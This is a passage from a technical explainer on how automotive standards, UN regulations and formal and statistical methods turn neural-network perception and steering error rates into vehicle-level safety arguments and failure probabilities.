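- check that the training and test data cover the conditions of use;
- test the network alone and as part of the system, both in simulation and physically;
- collect data after release and reassess the safety argument regularly.

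An annex lists typical performance metrics for machine learning, but developers have to set the thresholds themselves. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the network. ISO 21448 recommends this step for cars that drive without constant supervision, but is vague about how to do it.

### What the UN regulations limit

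Many countries outside the United States approve new cars under UN regulations, which include physical limits. Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, requires that the driver can still steer after power assistance fails, as *A Study on the Controllability of the Vehicle Steer-by-Wire Systems* (2020) notes. It also limits the lateral acceleration a lane-keeping system may produce in a passenger car to 3 m/s².

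This limit prevents violent swerves but not lane departures, because it restricts only how hard the car may steer, whether or not the direction is correct. A car that accelerated sideways at 3 m/s² from the middle of a highway lane would reach the line in 0.7 seconds, or slightly later because the acceleration takes time to build up.

Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which support steering and speed control over longer periods. Under the UN text, drivers always remain responsible and must monitor the system permanently. The rules are changing quickly. The regulation is in its "01 series" of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal to let systems operate without asking drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Earlier that year, a UN working party reviewed a proposed 02 series. A notice on EUR-Lex listed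 changes to Regulation 79 for possible adoption in March 2026.

None of these standards and regulations sets an acceptable error rate for a steering model, so each manufacturer has to derive and defend its own.

### A published safety framework

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), a safety case for a machine-learning component needs new kinds of evidence, such as assessments of data quality and tests of robustness.

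The framework that Werling and colleagues describe was the basis for the approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. It connects component errors to vehicle behaviour in four steps:

1. Identify the scenarios in which the car could cause harm.
2. Design a system with backups for each scenario.
3. Measure how often each component fails there.
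4. Simulate the whole system many times, with failures occurring at the measured rates, and compare the resulting risk with the acceptance criterion.

In a simplified example, a car uses a camera, a laser scanner and a radar to detect pedestrians, and it brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians, respectively. If they fail independently, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing only the complete car would take about 100 times as much data to support the same estimate.

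The weak point is the assumption that sensors fail independently. If heavy rain hid one pedestrian in 10,000 from two sensors at once, the failure rate would be about ten times as high. The full framework includes an analysis of such shared failures. But Werling and colleagues warn that their examples sacrifice some realism, particularly in the numbers, so outsiders cannot use them to check how safe the real car is.

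Werling and colleagues consider the existing standards sufficient for supervised systems because the driver can step in. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that engineers too often treat QM-rated AI components as harmless. Three of 20 supervising drivers in Wiggerich's study failed to intervene in time, which supports some caution about relying on the driver.

### What incident records contain

Real crashes should be the final check on these ratings, but official records have made it hard to link crashes to steering systems. When NHTSA published its assessment in 2018, the two national crash databases it examined had no code for a failure of lane keeping or lane centring. The researchers found no recalls directly attributable to such systems among cars from model years 2002 to 2015. They did find 12 relevant complaints from owners, most often that the system was unavailable or did not intervene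 when needed. Such complaints describe what the driver noticed and don't include the network's predictions.

Regulators are trying to improve this. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) records the adoption of guidance for approval authorities on sharing incident information through a common database. Safety data was still an issue in early 2026, when the chair of the UN working party invited all delegations to submit some, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

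Investigators need the car's internal signals to trace an incident back to a model error. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) used these signals to sort failures in production cars into errors of perception, planning and control. It also found that the cars often drifted towards the outside of bends, with the drift growing in proportion to the curvature. A crash report would record only that the car left its lane in a bend, while the internal signals can show whether the network misjudged the lane or the controller failed to follow it.

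## Can the chance of a hazard be calculated from an error rate?

An error rate alone is not enough to calculate how often a car will leave its lane, because that also depends on whether the errors occur in a row. Suppose a steering model processes 10 frames per second and gets 1% of them wrong, and the car leaves its lane after 10 wrong frames in a row. In an hour, the model processes 36,000 frames and gets about 360 wrong. If those errors are all isolated, the car stays in its lane, but if they come in runs of 10, it leaves the lane about 36 times.

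If errors in different frames are independent, the chance that ten wrong frames in a row begin at a given frame is about 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. At that rate, the car would leave its lane about once in 300 billion years of continuous driving.

Now suppose that after each wrong frame, the next one is also wrong with probability 0.9. Runs then last ten frames on average, so the 360 wrong frames form about 36 runs. A run reaches ten frames if the error continues nine times, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. About 14 runs an hour therefore last long enough for the car to leave its lane.

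In general, with N frames per hour, an error rate e, a probability q that an error continues, and m wrong frames needed for a departure,

$$\text{departures per hour} = N\,e\,(1-q)\,q^{\,m-1}$$

| Chance that an error continues | Average run | Departures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 frame | 0.0000000000000004 |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.35 |
| 80% | 5 frames | 9.7 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 14 |
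| 99% | 100 frames | 3.3 |

The error rate is 1% in every row. The number of departures falls again at 99% because the same 360 wrong frames form fewer, longer runs.

Real errors often persist because consecutive images show the same glare or worn markings. Developers can easily check for this by counting runs of consecutive errors in recorded driving. An hour of driving would contain about 356 runs if the errors were independent, but only about 36 if they persisted as in the example.

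The rule of ten wrong frames is a crude proxy for how the car moves. Researchers have proposed three kinds of method that include the controller and the vehicle.

| Method | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model | the network's error rates in each situation, the controller, a simple vehicle model | probability of violating a safety requirement |
| Error bounds | a limit on the network's error, the controller, a vehicle model | proof that the vehicle stays safe while the error stays within the limit |
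| Rare-event simulation | the driving software, a simulator, how common each driving condition is | estimated frequency of failures |

### From a confusion matrix to a probability

A Markov model lists the states a vehicle can be in and the probability of moving from each state to each other one. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the vehicle got there. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, build such a model from the probabilities in a classifier's confusion matrix:

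1. Fix what is really there, such as a pedestrian on the pavement.
2. For each position and speed of the car, go through every label the classifier might output.
3. Look up what the controller does in response to that label, and which state the car reaches.
4. Add the label's probability to the probability of that move.
5. Use a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of whole sequences of moves, to find how likely the car is to meet the requirement.

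In their example, a car starts in cell 1 of a road at a speed of 10 cells per step. It can change its speed by one cell per step and must stop in cell 56, just before a pedestrian. Since 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, it has to slow down at every one of the ten steps. The classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with 2/15 and "empty" with 3/15. The first two labels both make the car slow down, but at the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability of stopping in the right place is therefore

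$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^{9}\times\tfrac{10}{15}\approx 0.0895$$

The paper prints this as 0.895, which is ten times too high. The car stops correctly in 9% of approaches, not 90%.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier's errors are independent from step to step. If the first label instead persisted for the whole approach, the car would stop with probability 10/15, or 67%. Assuming independence overstates the danger here because one "empty" label is enough to prevent the stop. In the lane-keeping example, where the car left the lane only after ten errors in a row, the same assumption greatly understated the danger.

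Developers can also start from a required probability of safe behaviour. *Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that derives limits on the object detector's confusion matrix from that probability. The team responsible for the detector can then check on a test set whether it meets those limits.

### TaxiNet, a network that helps steer aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied a Markov model to an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the plane's sideways distance from the line and its heading. On 11,108 images, its mean absolute error was 1.185 metres for distance and 7.86° for heading. The system violates its requirements if the plane is more than 8 metres from the line or points more than 35° away from it.

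To get a confusion matrix from a network that outputs continuous numbers, the researchers divided the distances into five bands of 3.2 metres and the headings into three ranges of about 23°. TaxiNet's estimates fell in the correct distance band for 62% of images and the correct heading range for 70%.

One path through the published model shows how these errors lead to a hazard. The plane starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 26.6%, a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right, which leaves the plane right of the line and pointing right. The controller then turns right again with probability 3.7%, and the plane exceeds 35°. The probability of both turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The model checker adds up the probabilities of all such paths, and a query covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

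Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82% of the images, and accuracy on these rose to 66% for distance and 76% for heading. After a rejection, the system takes another image, giving up after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, it would give up about once in 30 million attempts. But if low sun caused the first rejection, it would probably cause the next nine too.

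The error rates are estimates from a limited number of images, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities. This took so much computation that they could cover only a very short horizon within two hours.

### One error rate for several conditions

The TaxiNet analysis assumes that each image is an independent draw from a mix that never changes. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested the effect of this assumption by splitting the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's accuracy for heading was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. They then built a separate Markov model for each lighting condition and calculated the highest probability of a violation over 40 steps, for a plane that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time.

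| Lighting | Highest probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the original assumption, although no real taxiway switches between day and night at every step. Its figure of 30.7% is plausible as an average, since the bright and dark rows would average 29% if half of all trips were bright and half were dark. But it is far too high for a trip in daylight and far too low for one in the dark.

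The chance of failure also depends on the road. In a simplified model of a small racing car, Watson and colleagues found that the highest failure probability was 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns. They warn that the models are coarse and that the high probabilities should not be taken literally, but developers can use such a large difference to decide where to look for problems.

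Longer trips need no new model if each stretch begins under suitable conditions. If the chance of a violation is at most ε in each stretch, then over k stretches it is at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

Watson and colleagues proved that in bright light, for a suitable range of starting positions, the chance of a hazard is at most 1% per 20 steps, which gives at most 18% over 400 steps. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, the limit was 30.6% per stretch, which gives at most 84% over five stretches.

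Persistent errors can be handled in much the same way, by including the cause of the error in the state. In the lane-keeping example, the model only has to record whether the last frame was wrong. This changes the calculated frequency of the hazard from once in 300 billion years to 14 times an hour. With real data, developers would have to estimate the probability that an error continues, which may differ between glare and worn markings.

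### When the vehicle goes somewhere new

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a Markov model still applies in a new environment. The researchers replace each error probability in the model with a confidence interval, then use a model checker to calculate the chance of a safe trip under the worst values in those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely its error probabilities are to lie inside the old intervals. This gives a two-part guarantee, such as 70% confidence that the model applies and, if it does, at least a 58% chance of a safe trip.

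One test used a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. The confidence that the model applied was 65% to 78% in four runs of the original environment and zero in all ten changed environments, where the vehicle reached the target in 2.5% to 50.5% of trips. The separation is clear, but the researchers left out smaller changes because they could not say whether the model should still apply. The method may therefore be less reliable when a change makes driving only slightly worse.

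The confidence figure is also the median over all the vehicle's states, so it can be high even if the model is wrong in the few states closest to the barrier, which matter most for safety.

The guaranteed chance of a safe trip depends strongly on how finely the researchers divide up the space. For the same vehicle and sensor, it was 3.6% with square cells 1 unit wide, 69.5% with cells 0.75 units wide, and 99.98% with cells half a unit wide. A low guarantee can therefore result from a grid that is too coarse rather than from a dangerous vehicle.

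### Proving that the controller tolerates the error

The order of the errors matters much less if none of them exceeds a known limit. Suppose a lane detector's estimate of the car's sideways position is never off by more than 0.3 metres, its estimate of the heading is correct, and the controller steers back without overshooting. A car that starts in the centre then stays within 0.3 metres of it, whether the errors alternate or all point the same way. That keeps the car inside a highway lane, but it could slightly cross the line on a local road, where the margin is 0.285 metres.

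A perception contract makes this kind of argument precise. For each true state of the vehicle, the contract gives a set of permitted estimates. As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it, two conditions must hold:

- **Conformance:** the network's estimate is always in the permitted set.
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any estimate from that set, the vehicle stays in a set of safe states.

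Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, 2021) developed an early version of this method for a lane-keeping system that used a network called LaneNet. They ran the network in a simulator and fitted a simple formula for its typical estimate at each position. They then defined the largest set of permitted estimates around the typical one that still kept the car safe, and used a software analysis program to verify the controller's code for every estimate in the set.

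The proof of correctness assumes that the network's estimates stay within the set the contract permits, but the researchers could only measure how often they did. The contract matched more than 90% of the network's behaviour in some conditions, and much less in parts of the state space. Even if only one estimate in ten fell outside the permitted set, that would average one per second at 10 frames per second. The proof does not cover what happens after such an estimate, although the car may well recover.

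Miao and colleagues use the idea while the car is driving. A second network estimates the range of true states that could have produced each output of the first. The software then passes the most dangerous of these states to the controller, for example the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead. They tested this in simulated cruise control with different weather and roads. In 45 scenarios where the original system had violated its safety requirement, the correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%), and trips took 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the estimated range did not always include the true state. Because they chose scenarios in which the original system had failed, the 73% does not show how often the corrected car would fail in ordinary driving.

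A proof also depends on the definition of "unsafe". In one example, Miao and colleagues count a car as unsafe once its centre is half a lane width from the lane centre, which puts half the car in the next lane. In a 3.6-metre lane, this allows a deviation of 1.8 metres, more than twice the highway margin.

### Calculating every position the car could reach

Reachability analysis starts with all the positions a vehicle might be in and calculates, step by step, all the positions it could reach over a given period. If none of them is unsafe, the vehicle is safe for that period. The calculation needs a limit on the network's error. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) estimate this limit from data in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*.

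The simplest version of the estimate uses the largest error from each of 1,000 recorded drives, sorted from smallest to largest. On a new drive under the same conditions, there is at least a 95% chance that every error stays below the 951st value. Each drive counts as one observation, so the estimate holds however the errors within a drive depend on each other. Geng and colleagues improve on this by setting separate limits for different parts of the road, since errors are larger near corners.

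The method was tested on a one-tenth-scale model of a racing car that uses a laser scanner to steer around a corner. The calculation showed that the car would stay at least 21 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds, as long as the errors stayed within the set limits. This calculation took 212.5 hours. In a separate set of 2,000 drives, the errors stayed within the limits 97.5% of the time.

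A guarantee of 95% is weak for a car that drives all day. An hour contains 720 periods of five seconds, so the error could exceed its limit in about 36 of them. Most would probably end safely, but the proof does not cover them. To allow at most one such period in 1,000 hours, developers using this method would need about 720,000 recorded periods, or 1,000 hours of driving, to set the limit.

Some researchers avoid a separate error limit by replacing the camera with another neural network that generates images. The program can then analyse the image generator, controller and vehicle together. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses this set-up for an emergency braking system that must stop before an obstacle. The generator creates an image from the distance to the obstacle and four random numbers, each between −0.01 and 0.01. A proof for this system covers only the images that the generator can produce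 within those limits, so it does not apply to fog or an unusual obstacle if the generator never produces them.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

It can also be hard to say what a complete driving system would have to prove. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to avoid a lorry coming from behind. Instead of trying to prove that the car always behaves correctly, the paper estimates the probability of a dangerous event in ordinary traffic:

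$$p_\gamma = P\bigl(f(X)\le\gamma\bigr)$$

Here X describes the traffic and other conditions of a simulated drive, f(X) is the lowest time to collision during that drive, and γ is the limit below which the drive counts as dangerous.

The obvious way to estimate the chance of a failure is to simulate many drives under randomly drawn conditions and count the failures. Estimating a failure probability p with relative error r takes about 1/(p r²) drives. If one drive in 1,000 fails, an estimate accurate to 1% takes ten million drives, the figure given in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019).

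Importance sampling needs fewer drives because it simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur. It then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes the standard formula:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{f^*(x_i)}$$

Here, I is 1 if the drive fails and 0 otherwise, f (not the time to collision above) is how common the conditions are in reality, and f* is how common they are in the simulation.

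Suppose dense fog affects one drive in 1,000, and a car fails in 10% of foggy drives and never otherwise. The true failure rate is one in 10,000. In 1,000 ordinary simulated drives, we would probably see no failures. If we instead make half of the drives foggy, we expect about 50 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. This estimate is typically within about 14% of the true rate. We would need about half a million ordinary drives to match that accuracy.

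The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed frequency of each driving condition. If the simulation assumes fog on one drive in 1,000 but fog actually affects one in 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. If the car also fails in low sun but the simulation doesn't include low sun, simulating more drives will not reveal that failure.

Adaptive splitting doesn't require developers to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. It works towards a failure in stages:

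1. Simulate a batch of drives and measure how close each came to breaking the safety rule.
2. Keep the most dangerous ones, for example the top 10%.
3. Copy these drives and continue them from their dangerous moments with new random events.
4. Repeat until some of them break the rule.
5. Multiply the shares that passed each stage.

If 10% of drives pass each of five stages, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With 1,000 drives per stage, this takes 5,000 drives, while ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 to expect one failure. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) reports that a version of this method outperformed both ordinary simulation and importance sampling on several traffic rules. The method still needs a good measure of closeness to failure. A network that suddenly loses a lane line may show no sign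 of danger in the earlier stages.

All these estimates describe the simulated world, so even one within 1% of the simulated failure rate doesn't help much if the simulator misses as many failures as it did in Stocco and colleagues' tests with a small car. A search for failures, such as the one that varied the fog along the road, can use a less accurate simulator because developers can try each failure on a real car, but it doesn't show how often those failures would happen.

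### How far a car must drive without failing

Real driving avoids the problem of an unrealistic simulator, but it takes a lot of driving to show that failures are rare. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

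For driving, the distance D replaces n, and the bound is 3/D failures per kilometre. DAVE-2 drove 16 kilometres on the Garden State Parkway without an intervention, which shows only that its intervention rate was below one per 5.3 kilometres.

To demonstrate a given failure rate, a car has to drive, without failing, about three times the average distance that rate allows between failures. If it fails once during the test, the factor rises from 3 to 4.7.

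| At most one failure per | Distance needed with no failure | Distance needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 1,500 km | 2,400 km |
| 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 470,000 km |
| 150 million km | 450 million km | 710 million km |

The first row is the distance between failures that NVIDIA reported for its best PilotNet version. The second is Werling and colleagues' example for supervised lane keeping, which takes 3,000 hours of driving at 100 km/h without a failure. The third is an invented target for fatal crashes. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need just over ten years to reach 450 million kilometres.

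These distances assume independent trials under the conditions in which people will use the car. Frames are not independent, so 300 correct frames from a 30-second clip do not show that fewer than 1% of frames are wrong in general. Similarly, a car that drives the same 10 kilometres 30,000 times in fine weather covers the 300,000 kilometres in the second row, but may never encounter the worn markings or low sun that would make it fail.

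The bound also applies to only one version of the software. A retrained network may fail in places where the old one did not, so developers can count the earlier kilometres only if they have good evidence that the change made nothing worse.
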